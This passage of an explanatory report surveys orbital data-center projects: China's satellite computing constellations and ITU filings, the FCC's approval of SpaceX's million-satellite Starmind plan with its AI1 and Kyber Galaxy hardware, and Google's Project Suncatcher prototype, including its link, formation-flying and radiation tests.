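Zhang said that in 2027 the institute and its consortium would speed up work on a second-generation test satellite and on power, cooling and assembly in orbit. They also intend to run more tests in space and move from technical trials to small-scale demonstrations. The announcement does not give the second satellite's launch date, power or number of cards.

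This is vaguer than the November 2025 plan, which called for a first computing constellation by the end of 2027. Yang and Wang reported then that the first phase would include several test satellites for computing and others for relaying data. The project has one satellite in orbit and 13 months left, and it has already been delayed by half a year. It will probably miss that goal unless two or three test satellites count as a constellation.

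## Who else in China is putting computers in orbit?

Orbital Chenguang has the largest credit lines of any Chinese company in this field, but only one satellite. Three other efforts have launched more: the Three-Body constellation, the private company ADA Space and the university network Tiansuan. Nearly everything they do in orbit is on-board processing. State bodies have much bigger plans but have published few details.

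### Three-Body

Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The provincial government set up the lab in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, so public money probably covers much of the cost. ADA Space, based in Chengdu, built the twelve satellites that launched in May 2025. The company also lists them as the first group of its own constellation, so adding the two constellations' totals can count them twice.

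Together the satellites are rated at 5,000 TOPS. By February 2026, according to 反熵, the team had linked six of them under one operating system, which manages their processors, storage and connections as a shared pool. In principle, a satellite with a heavy workload can then use the others' capacity.

SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* reported 11 AI models on the linked satellites. By late July the constellation had 20, according to China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). One of them interprets satellite images and has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Besides classifying gamma-ray bursts, the lab is testing fire detection, crop monitoring and air pollution tracking.

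Li Chao, a chief engineer at the lab, told China Daily that less than 10% of satellite data is used effectively, because links to the ground are slow. Li expects 3,000 observation satellites to produce 300 petabytes a day by 2032, enough to occupy about 100,000 servers. That is 100 terabytes per satellite. The need may be much smaller. If each satellite produced 1 to 2 terabytes a day, as in Wang and colleagues' example, 1,000 to 2,000 servers would be enough.

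The lab wants about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032. SpaceNews gives the final target as one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, and compares it to today's most powerful supercomputer. The comparison probably overstates the network's power, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers and AI ratings usually use much shorter ones. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, already has more than 92.5 exaflops of AI computing on the ground, according to the China Securities Journal's *构建“天地一张算力网” 仍需跨越多重技术挑战* (2026).

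### ADA Space

ADA Space's own program, Star Compute, aims for 2,800 satellites. Of these, 2,400 would be for inference and 400 for training, according to Deng (2026) in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*. The company wants about 1,000 in service by 2030 and the rest by 2035, with links to more than 100 data centers on the ground, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026).

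On 14 October 2026 it launched eight more satellites, this time into dawn-dusk orbits. Xinhua's *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (2026) lists what they will test:

- liquid cooling at the 10-kilowatt level
- very large fold-out radiators
- laser links between satellites and to the ground
- training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots

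Chenguang-1 is meant to study much the same problems. The cooling system is bigger than a satellite with a 6-kilowatt peak would need. Six of the eight satellites carry computers from the Shanghai company Oriental Tiansuan. Each is rated at about 2 petaflops and has 16 terabytes of storage, according to a company statement (东方天算, 2026). Together they would have more than twice the rated speed of the first twelve satellites, if both figures use the same number format.

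ADA Space has also gone further than the other two groups in running work sent from the ground. In November 2025 it put Qwen3, a general language model from Alibaba, on its satellites. The People's Daily's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026) describes a later test with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A person on the ground gave an instruction in ordinary language, a model in orbit worked out what to do, and the satellite sent commands to a robot on the ground, which carried them out. The system passed 19 technical tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

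This work comes entirely from the ground, but a chip inside the robot or a nearby server could do it too, probably for much less. The approach would be more useful commercially in places without a ground network, such as ships or remote mines.

ADA Space has an established business, but not yet in orbital computing for users on the ground. In 2025 it had revenue of 703 million yuan and lost 256 million. Most of the revenue came from software and services based on satellite data, and most of the rest from building satellites for customers. In April 2026, the same month Orbital Chenguang announced its credit lines, ADA Space raised 3.55 billion yuan by selling shares. That is a sixteenth of the value of Orbital Chenguang's credit lines, but ADA Space can spend it without a bank's approval.

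The money will cover only a small part of the cost of 2,800 satellites. In spring 2026 the company had orders for 37 satellites worth 1.23 billion yuan, or about 33 million each. At that price, a thousand would cost 33 billion yuan, more than nine times what the company raised in April, though mass production should bring the price down. The company also needs government approval for its satellites, and by that spring China's main planning agency had approved 60 more.

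### Tiansuan and its computing cloud

Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications began the Tiansuan constellation in 2021 and eventually wants 300 satellites. It is unclear how many are in orbit. *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit* (Xin, 2026) counted eight in July 2026. A month later, Xinhua reported 16 satellites in orbit and seven ground stations. The higher satellite count may include partners' satellites that carry the university's equipment.

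The project has concentrated on software. Engineers usually write a satellite's software for its particular hardware and fix its tasks before launch. The university's first satellite, BUPT-1, tested methods from cloud computing instead. BUPT-2 carried a server that the university designed, and the team used the satellite to test updates to containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Containers let an operator put new programs on a satellite long after launch and run the same program on different machines. 反熵 argues that without this, each computing satellite would remain an expensive special-purpose device, and a large constellation would be very costly to manage.

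The computing cloud that entered regular experimental service in August builds on this work. It has completed hundreds of computing calls for more than 100 users, according to the Global Times' *World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026). That is only a handful of calls per user on average, which suggests that most are trying it out rather than depending on it. The tasks named in the article are also experimental, such as 6G communications and distributed storage.

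The university reports an efficiency of 10 tokens per joule for large models. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 50 joules, as much as a 10-watt lamp uses in five seconds. Small models need far less energy per token than large ones, and the university does not name the model in its report, so the figure is hard to compare with those for data centers on the ground.

### Newer companies

*Tiansuan* (天算) means roughly "computing in the sky", and several separate organizations use it in their names.

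Beijing Zhongke Tiansuan Technology, which appears to be the company known in English as Comospace, raised hundreds of millions of yuan in March 2026. Its investors include the Shanghai Future Industry Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group, both backed by local government money. The company wants to have 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs in orbit by 2030, according to Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026). Caixin's summary also mentions a one-square-kilometer solar array that would supply more than 100 megawatts. If each chip drew about a kilowatt, 10,000 of them would need only about 10 megawatts, so the array may be planned for a later stage.

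Oriental Tiansuan, which made the computers on ADA Space's new satellites, plans its own constellation. It is also working with the startup Guangbenwei on a satellite that would compute with light. Shanghai Bailing Aerospace has raised tens of millions of yuan for a platform of about 100 kilowatts, close to the power of SpaceX's AI1. That might pay for design work and small tests, but hardly for the platform itself. Zhongke Xingyun (中科星云) of Hefei is another entrant.

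Fudan University and a Shanghai company announced Xingshu, or Star Hub, in July. It would have around 1,000 satellites, and customers in shipping, energy or finance could rent computing by the hour. Most of the services Xin lists, such as weather forecasts, disaster warnings and power grid inspections, are based on satellite observations.

### How much of this is a data center?

Very little of China's computing in orbit so far uses data sent up from the ground. Chinese officials and researchers call that kind *dishu tiansuan* (地数天算) and distinguish it from *tianshu tiansuan*, or on-board processing. Three-Body does on-board processing, as does PEGA-SUS1, a test satellite launched on 20 September 2026. According to China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026), PEGA-SUS1 could examine its own pictures for a fire, estimate the area and send down only the result.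 ADA Space's robot test is the clearest example of computing in space on ground data. Tiansuan's cloud accepts jobs from outside users, as a data center does, but it is still a research platform.

Guo Liang, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described three stages of orbital computing to the People's Daily. In the first, a single satellite processes its own data. In the second, satellites link up and share spare capacity. In the third, large dedicated computing nodes serve other spacecraft and users on the ground. The newspaper says China is testing in orbit and starting to network satellites, which puts it somewhere between the first and second stages.

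Some large Chinese companies don't expect to move much computing from the ground into orbit. Under China Mobile's plan, satellites would process raw data from space and handle jobs in places that ground networks cannot reach. Data centers on the ground would still train and run large models, according to the China Securities Journal. China Mobile would be an obvious customer for an orbital data center, so its plan is a bad sign for demand, at least in the near term.

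Faster links to the ground are an alternative to on-board processing. In January 2026 a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute used a laser to send 12.656 terabits from the satellite AIRSAT-02 to the ground in at most 108 seconds, 反熵 reports. That is about 1.6 terabytes, or roughly a day's pictures from the satellite in Wang and colleagues' example. Such a link needs clear sky and a ground station within view, so on-board processing would still be quicker for urgent pictures, such as those of a forest fire. For less urgent pictures, sending everything down might be simpler. The same links would help an orbital data center, which has to move large amounts of data to and from the ground.

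### CASC's gigawatt plan

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the country's main state space contractor, has the most ambitious schedule. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that CASC would "construct gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure" under a five-year plan running from 2026 to 2030 (translation from Reuters, quoted in Developing Telecoms' *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years*).

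MEA Tech Watch's *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years* (2026) took this to mean that CASC would deploy gigawatt-class data centers within five years. The quoted words do not commit CASC to that schedule. CASC could begin construction during the five-year plan and finish later, and "gigawatt-class" may describe the intended final size. Finishing by 2030 would also put CASC five years ahead of the Beijing project, which has a similar target for 2035. The reports give no budget, number of satellites or launch dates.

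CASC still matters more than a startup with the same slogan would, because the central government owns it and it builds the Long March rockets and much of China's space hardware.

China may also build a national constellation. In April, Yu Guobin, a deputy director at the agency that oversees China's defense industry, said that the China National Space Administration had started a feasibility study of a space computing constellation and convened an expert group (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育*). The industry ministry was preparing policies to speed up the sector's development, according to *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026). The study could end in a decision not to build, but if the state does go ahead, city projects such as Orbital Chenguang's could become suppliers to the national constellation or lose out to it.

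### Does Beijing force companies to cooperate?

In June 2026, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau approved a Space Computing Industry Innovation Center, which the university behind Tiansuan leads with companies. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* called the center a "forced chip and satellite alliance". The article says China is making companies work together, but it cites no rule or order requiring them to join.

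Chinese accounts don't mention one either. The center has an operating company, Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology, and an alliance of members. According to the China Securities Journal, the center's four jobs are joint research, shared test facilities, technical standards and finding commercial uses. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) lists 108 "initial prospective members" of the alliance, which suggests that they could choose whether to join.

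The center does not unify the industry either. The satellite maker GalaxySpace is a member, according to Zhang and Li (2026), in *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation*. But GalaxySpace also helped found a separate research institute in Yizhuang, in the south of Beijing. That institute plans its own test satellite before 2028, according to cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Yizhuang convenes space-computing symposium with BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others* (2026). The Astro-future Institute, which has a 54-member consortium, is a third Beijing group. Tianjin and Chengdu have also set up centers, according to CCPIT's *Chinese cities make forays into space computing* (2026).

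Membership therefore looks voluntary, though state-owned companies may find it hard to refuse a city government's invitation. Private companies have reasons to accept, since members could use the test facilities and influence the standards.

The center's computing targets are 200 petaflops by 2027, 3,000 by 2029 and 30,000 by 2030, if the "P" in Taibo Network's *The Beijing Space Computing Industry Innovation Center has been officially unveiled* (2026) stands for petaflops. The Astro-future Institute's target for 2030 is 400,000 petaflops, about 13 times as high. Both have support from the same city, and neither has explained how it would launch so much hardware in four years.

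### Filings for 193,428 satellites

In December 2025, China filed plans for two satellite constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency where countries register satellite frequencies and orbits. Each would have 96,714 satellites, for a combined total more than ten times the number of working satellites in orbit at the time.

A filing secures a place in a queue, and operators that file later for the same frequencies generally have to agree with those ahead of them on how to avoid radio interference. The filing does not give China ownership of an orbit or keep other countries' satellites out of it. Companies also still need launch and radio permits from their own governments.

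To keep its place, a country has to launch. For large constellations in the main commercial frequency bands, the ITU's rules set these deadlines:

| Time after filing | Date for the Chinese filings | Satellites required for each constellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | End of 2032 | At least one, in a planned orbit for 90 days |
| 9 years | End of 2034 | 10%, or about 9,700 |
| 12 years | End of 2037 | 50%, or about 48,400 |
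| 14 years | End of 2039 | All 96,714 |

If a country misses a target, the ITU cuts its registered constellation to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the 10% deadline, twice that number at the 50% deadline, or the actual number at the final deadline. If China had 1,000 CTC-1 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, it could keep a registration for 10,000.

Filing costs far less than building satellites, so countries often file for many more than they will launch. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 in 2021. China's filings for nearly 200,000 satellites are therefore poor evidence that it plans to build that many.

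The ITU filings are even weaker evidence of a plan for data centers. A new radio spectrum institute in Xiong'an, near Beijing, made them. One of its founders is China SatNet, the state company building a satellite internet network. No public document clearly connects the filings with Orbital Chenguang, CASC's gigawatt plan or any other computing project. An ITU filing covers radio frequencies, which an internet constellation needs in large amounts to reach its users. A computing constellation could send most of its data by laser, which needs no ITU registration, and use radio mainly for control.

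## What does SpaceX plan, and what has it been allowed to do?

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to launch up to one million Starmind computing satellites. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026 and gave the company until November 2033 to put the first one into service. For now, SpaceX may launch them only to orbits below 600 kilometers. None has flown yet, and the plan depends on Starship, a giant rocket the company is still testing.

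### From application to approval

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 to operate orbital data centers, and the FCC opened the application for public comment five days later. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX asked for orbits at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, some sun-synchronous and others tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would pass through the Earth's shadow on nearly every lap, so constant sunlight was not the only aim.

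Three days after applying, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. Musk said the main reason was orbital computing. He argued that AI would need more electricity and cooling than could be supplied on the ground, and that orbit would be the cheapest place to run it within two to three years. The merger also gave xAI, which was spending heavily on data centers, a richer parent company. It gave Starmind a likely first customer, because xAI trains and runs the Grok models and could send some of that work to orbit. Work from xAI would be weak evidence of outside demand, but Orbital Chenguang has no such in-house customer.

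In June SpaceX presented AI1, its first Starmind design, and went public. The listing raised a record $75 billion, and orbital data centers were part of the pitch to investors, as Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*. SpaceX also warned investors that the technology might never become commercially viable. The company is not obliged to spend the money on Starmind, and Starship, the Starlink internet network and xAI's data centers on the ground also need funding.

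The FCC approved SpaceX's application in November, ten months after the company filed it. SpaceX's shares rose only 1.3% that day, probably because investors had expected the decision.

### AI1

AI1 has a 70-meter span and an average of 120 kilowatts for computing. Its planned peak is 150 kilowatts, 25 times that of Chenguang-1.

A liquid coolant would carry the heat to a 110-square-meter radiator. At average power, each square meter would have to shed about 1.1 kilowatts, or roughly 550 watts from each face if both faces radiate. That is close to the 500 watts per square meter that Zhang gives for Chenguang-1.

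SpaceX expects the first launches in late 2027 and plans tests on Starlink satellites before then. Musk has said AI1 could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027. New spacecraft are often late, and AI1 also needs a new computer, so a delay into 2028 would not be surprising.

### Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia announced that computer, Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December. According to Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, Nvidia worked with SpaceX to adapt it from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform for data centers on the ground. It has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct them, and takes up a third of the usual room. The launch is planned for 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*.

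With 72 GPUs sharing 120 kilowatts, each gets about 1.7 kilowatts, near what the newest AI chips draw on the ground. The CPUs and the network between the chips would run on the same supply, so AI1 would have little power to spare.

The number of GPUs matters because a model that fits on one satellite doesn't need the slow links between satellites. On the ground, a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs has about 20 terabytes of fast memory. If Kyber Galaxy has as much, one satellite could hold a model with trillions of parameters and answer requests without using other satellites. That would suit inference well but help much less with training leading models.

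No one has yet run anything like this in orbit. Starcloud-1 carried a single Nvidia H100, and Chenguang-1 carries eight cards. Radiation errors and failed parts are also a bigger problem in a machine whose 72 GPUs work together, because one fault can interrupt a job that many of them share.

AI spacecraft other than SpaceX's could also use the platform, according to Wall (2026) in *The heart of Starmind*, so SpaceX's American rivals might be able to buy much the same computer.

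### What the license allows

The license covers six orbital shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, a much narrower range than SpaceX requested. The satellites would send most of their data by laser, which the FCC does not license. The radio system in the order is a backup for tracking and commanding satellites in an emergency.

SpaceX can't yet use four of the six shells. The FCC found that the company's plan for avoiding space debris met its rules only below 600 kilometers. Before launching anything higher, SpaceX has to apply for a change to the license and include a final debris plan.

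At 500 kilometers, air resistance pulls a dead satellite down within several years, but at 1,000 kilometers the air is so thin that the satellite can stay up for centuries. A working satellite can steer itself down from either height, so the danger comes from the ones that fail. If SpaceX had 500,000 satellites in the higher shells and 1% failed, 5,000 large objects would be left there, unable to avoid collisions.

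FCC rules normally require a satellite in low Earth orbit to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX asked to move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, but the FCC put off a decision because it did not have enough information. A satellite in a disposal orbit around the Earth stays there as junk. Sending it into orbit around the Sun would solve that problem, but from an altitude of 1,000 kilometers this takes a change of speed of at least 3 kilometers per second, about twelve times as much as dropping it into the atmosphere. The extra propellant would reduce the weight available for computers.

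The restriction affects some of the most useful orbits, the higher dawn-dusk ones with the least time in shadow. Below 600 kilometers, SpaceX would need more battery capacity or have to let the chips idle for part of some orbits.

The FCC's Space Bureau issued the order using powers delegated by the commissioners, so the commissioners themselves did not vote on it. Opponents can ask them to review the decision, and normally must do so before going to court.

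### Deadlines to 2040

The FCC's order sets a final deadline of November 2040 for SpaceX to launch all one million satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites the order for this date, and *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives the same one. However, Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch them all.

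| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Average launched per day since the previous deadline | Computing power at 120 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | – | 120 kilowatts |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 | 12 gigawatts |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 | 60 gigawatts |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 | 120 gigawatts |

The daily averages are based on SpaceX doing only the minimum by each date, and they leave out replacements. Starlink satellites are designed to last about five years. If Starmind satellites last as long, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million in service. It has a little over 11,000 satellites in orbit after seven and a half years of Starlink launches.

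SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from launch deadlines. The FCC refused but gave it more time than usual. The FCC's normal schedule, which it applied to the second generation of Starlink, requires half the satellites within 6 years and the rest within 9. Starmind's deadlines fall after 7, 9, 12 and 14 years, the same intervals the ITU uses for large constellations, including the two China filed in December 2025.

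The ITU reduces the size of a constellation that falls behind schedule, while Riley reports that missing any of the FCC's deadlines would void SpaceX's license. SpaceX could probably avoid that by asking for more time, as Amazon did in January for its own internet satellites, or for a license covering fewer satellites. The deadlines are therefore a poor guide to how many satellites SpaceX will launch.

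SpaceX has to report twice a year how many Starmind satellites it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service, so its progress should be easy to follow.

### 120 gigawatts or 175?

A million AI1 satellites would supply their computers with an average of 120 gigawatts and a peak of 150 gigawatts. That average is about two and a half times what all the world's data centers drew, on average, in 2024.

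Some reports put the constellation at 175 gigawatts. That would require 175 kilowatts per satellite, more than the peak SpaceX has published for AI1. A later, larger satellite might reach that level, and SpaceX has told the FCC that it will use different hardware versions in different shells.

Even the 120-gigawatt figure is only the output of the first design multiplied by the most satellites the license allows. The early deadlines are more useful for comparing SpaceX with China. Beijing's plan calls for at least one gigawatt by 2035, which would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites. SpaceX would have to launch twelve times as many by then to keep its license, so it could miss that deadline by a wide margin and still have more computing power in orbit than the Beijing project's target.

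### Why ask for a million?

Satellite operators often seek permission for far more satellites than they build. SpaceX originally sought 42,000 for Starlink and has about a quarter of that number in orbit, which is still far more than any other operator has.

Filing a large request with the FCC costs little. An applicant pays fees and normally posts a bond of a few million dollars, which it can lose if it does not launch the satellites. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive the bond for Starmind.

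Asking for more satellites also leaves room for the regulator to cut the number. SpaceX requested nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites, and the FCC approved 7,500 in 2022. In January 2026 it approved another 7,500 and deferred the remaining 14,988, including those above 600 kilometers, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). For Starmind, the FCC approved the full number even though no satellite of that type had flown.

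An early claim on radio frequencies matters less for Starmind than for most constellations, for which it is the biggest benefit, because SpaceX asked to use its frequencies on a "non-interference, unprotected basis". On those terms, SpaceX must not disturb other users and can't demand protection from them.

The company mainly gains flexibility, since it can expand for years without starting a new application. A million satellites also appeals to investors more than ten thousand would, which may have influenced the number, since SpaceX applied less than five months before its stock market listing. The plan is still serious. SpaceX has published a design and found a chip supplier, and it already builds and launches satellites in the thousands.

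### Amazon and Viasat

Two competitors in satellite internet, Amazon and Viasat, asked the FCC to reject the application. Amazon called it "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it was meeting a surge in demand for AI computing, but demand for computing does not show that anyone can launch a million satellites.

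The FCC rejected both petitions, finding that its rules don't limit how many satellites one constellation can have. The order does include safeguards to protect existing networks from radio interference, as CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes.

Amazon is probably right that SpaceX will not have a million satellites by 2040. But the FCC's approval does not mean it found the plan feasible. The agency checks radio use and the debris plan, and relies on deadlines to deal with companies that promise too much.

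Both sides had other interests. Amazon competes with Starlink and was behind on its own launches. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly sided with SpaceX in March, months before the decision, when he told Amazon to worry about its own constellation, which was going to be about 1,000 satellites short of a deadline. He later presented the approval as a way to extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence". Carr's statements suggest that the FCC was keen to approve the application, though they don't make the legal reasoning wrong.

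### Astronomers

The American Astronomical Society also petitioned against the plan, and said after the approval that it was "disheartened and dismayed". The European Southern Observatory (ESO) said the project would "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet".

Sunlight reflected from satellites leaves streaks on telescope images. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are overhead and in full sunlight at twilight, when astronomers search for asteroids that orbit close to the Sun. The hot radiators of computing satellites would also glow in infrared light, so they would be bright to infrared telescopes even in the Earth's shadow, where ordinary satellites become hard to see.

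The FCC replied that effects on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction and that infrared brightness has nothing to do with a radio license. The astronomers answer that no other American agency licenses satellites with these effects in mind, so if the FCC does not consider them, nobody will. This is a real gap in the rules, but it does not mean that the FCC has the legal power to fill it.

### Environmental groups

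Earthjustice and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) objected that the FCC had approved the plan without an environmental review. They argue that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions, requires one. Tim Whitehouse, who heads PEER, called the approval "reckless" and cited pollution, debris and harm to wildlife (Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026)).

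A satellite that burns up leaves metal particles in the upper atmosphere. With a million satellites lasting five years each, an average of almost 550 would re-enter every day. Scientists do not yet know how much harm that would do. Leaving old satellites in disposal orbits would avoid this pollution but add to the debris in space.

The FCC said that environmental effects were also outside its jurisdiction. It had laid the basis for this position eight weeks earlier, when it exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, as Jewett (2026) reported in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

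The groups could challenge the decision in court, but recent rulings would make it harder to win. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's approval of 7,500 Starlink satellites without a full environmental review. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what such reviews must cover. The groups can argue that this case is different because it involves a million satellites, more than 130 times as many as in the Starlink decision.

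The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a "robust technical review" covering launches, re-entry and the combined effect of several constellations, but did not oppose orbital data centers outright. The FCC's debris conditions meet part of that request, but they apply only to SpaceX. The foundation lists nine companies that plan orbital data centers. Five are American and need FCC approval, and only SpaceX has it so far.

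The Department of Commerce may eventually take on the wider questions. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* describes an executive order that calls for the department to evaluate ways of regulating new kinds of space activity. Congress has also tried for nearly a decade to pass a broad commercial space law.

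## What are Google and other Western firms building?

Google is designing a data center made of dozens of satellites that would fly a few hundred meters apart and work as one machine. Its first prototype reached orbit on 1 October 2026 and has run a language model on a single chip. Blue Origin and Starcloud have each asked the FCC to approve tens of thousands of satellites, almost none of which have been built. Kepler and Axiom Space have small computers in orbit, mainly to process other satellites' data.

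### Why Google wants its satellites close together

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and is funding it as a long-term research project. The satellites need very fast connections to train a large model together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link should carry about 10 terabits per second, a hundred times as much as the fastest commercial laser links in space.

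Optical equipment made for data centers on the ground can come close to that. It sends 24 slightly different colors of infrared light along the same path, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. But the receiver needs about 0.24 milliwatts of light. Over 5,000 kilometers, the beam from a 10-centimeter telescope spreads into a spot at least 190 meters wide, and a similar telescope at the other end catches at most 1.6 microwatts, which is 150 times too little.

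Halving the distance between satellites quadruples the light that arrives. The team calculated that all 24 colors would work at up to about 300 kilometers, so the 10-terabit goal does not by itself require satellites to fly 100 to 200 meters apart.

Satellites flying that close can also replace one large telescope with several small ones, each with its own beam, because a beam spreads so little over a few kilometers or less. An opening 10 centimeters wide has room for four beams when the satellites are 1.25 kilometers apart and 16 when they are 320 meters apart. Sixteen beams of 9.6 terabits per second each would carry about 150 terabits per second.

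Google's laboratory test reached 800 gigabits per second, as much as two of the 24 colors on one beam would carry. The team used off-the-shelf parts, so the result suggests that the equipment works without a fiber. The team did not test whether two moving satellites can keep their beams on target. A 5-kilometer link requires aim accurate to about one millimeter per kilometer, which commercial laser terminals already achieve over much longer distances.

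### How 81 satellites stay together

Satellites whose orbits have the same average size take the same time to circle the Earth, so they don't drift apart. Google's example uses 81 such orbits with slightly different shapes. A satellite on a slightly elliptical orbit dips below the center of the cluster, speeds up and gets ahead, then rises above the center, slows down and falls behind. Seen from the center, it traces an ellipse twice as long as it is high on every lap, without using propellant.

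The Earth's bulge gradually distorts this pattern. The team found that slightly changing the ellipse's proportions, from 2:1 to 2:1.0037, would remove most of the drift. Each satellite would then need to correct its speed by less than 3 meters per second a year for every kilometer it is from the center, which is easy for ordinary thrusters. The team calls this calculation simplistic. Air resistance would require further corrections if it slowed some satellites more than others.

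Nobody has flown so many satellites so close together. Neighboring satellites would collide at well under a meter per second, which might break a solar panel but would not shatter a satellite, as debris can at 10 kilometers per second. If debris did shatter one, the fragments could hit any of the 80 other satellites within two kilometers.

The design doesn't specify how much power each satellite would have. The team bases its cost estimates on a recent Starlink model whose solar panels supply an estimated 28 kilowatts. A cluster of 81 such satellites would have about 2.3 megawatts, enough for some 20 racks of AI chips. The number of satellites can grow with the square of the cluster's radius, so a cluster ten times as wide could hold about 8,100 and supply nearly 230 megawatts.

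### What failed first in the proton beam

Google ran its proton test on a Trillium TPU and its host server at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran memory tests, computing tests and a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots.

Gradual wear depends on the total radiation dose. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, the team expects about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the first part to show problems, after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the expected mission dose. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried, so wear probably won't end a satellite's life.

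Single particles also caused sudden errors. In the beam, the chip made an undetected error about once every 17 rad, equivalent to nine a year in orbit. The memory also had errors that the system detected but could not correct, equivalent to three or four a year.

Those rates are low for one chip but not for a large training run. A run on 10,000 chips would have about 240 undetected errors and more than 90 detected ones a day. Unless the software could work around a faulty chip, it would have to go back to a saved copy of the model about every 15 minutes. In inference, an undetected error normally spoils only one answer.

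The real error rate could be higher. The beam contained only protons, while cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which do more damage per hit.

### The first prototype

Google's partner on the satellites is Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth from space. Planet said the original plan was to launch two prototypes by early 2027 and fly them in tandem with a fast link between them. Google instead launched a single satellite first, to test the chips, and intends to launch a linked pair in 2027.

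Google relied on a competitor, SpaceX, to launch the first satellite, which flew on a Falcon 9 with more than 100 other spacecraft. Google also has financial ties to SpaceX, having bought a stake in the company in 2015.

After about three weeks of checks, engineers asked the satellite's AI model, Gemma 4, which Google lets anyone download and run, for a haiku about being a TPU in orbit. The reply arrived as the satellite passed over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called it the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The record is narrow because TPUs are Google's own chips, and Starcloud had already run an earlier Gemma model in orbit on an Nvidia chip in 2025.

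Google's Suncatcher satellite carries four TPUs but can use only one at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). Its solar panels supply up to 1 kilowatt, a sixth of Chenguang-1's peak power.

Reports disagree about why the chip has to stop. Stanciuc attributes the limit to power. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, attributes it to heat and gives a limit of 15 minutes. 新智元, in *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), also cites heat. Heat is a likely cause, because the satellite's panels are in almost constant sunlight and should supply steady power. But a Google employee said that the model ran on stored solar energy, so power may be short as well. A commercial data center would have to run its chips around the clock, which this satellite cannot do.

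The mission is due to last a year and will provide only limited evidence about radiation. With one chip running at a time, Google should expect at most about nine undetected errors, and fewer because of the breaks. If the shielding is similar to what the team assumed, the chips will absorb about 150 rad, far less than the dose at which the memory began to show errors. The test could still reveal a serious problem, such as an error rate ten times higher than expected.

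Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the satellite "a very minimal test". According to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025), Google's early research found that neither physics nor cost rules out the idea, but that cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability still need work. Google has not committed to building a working data center in orbit.

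### Starcloud

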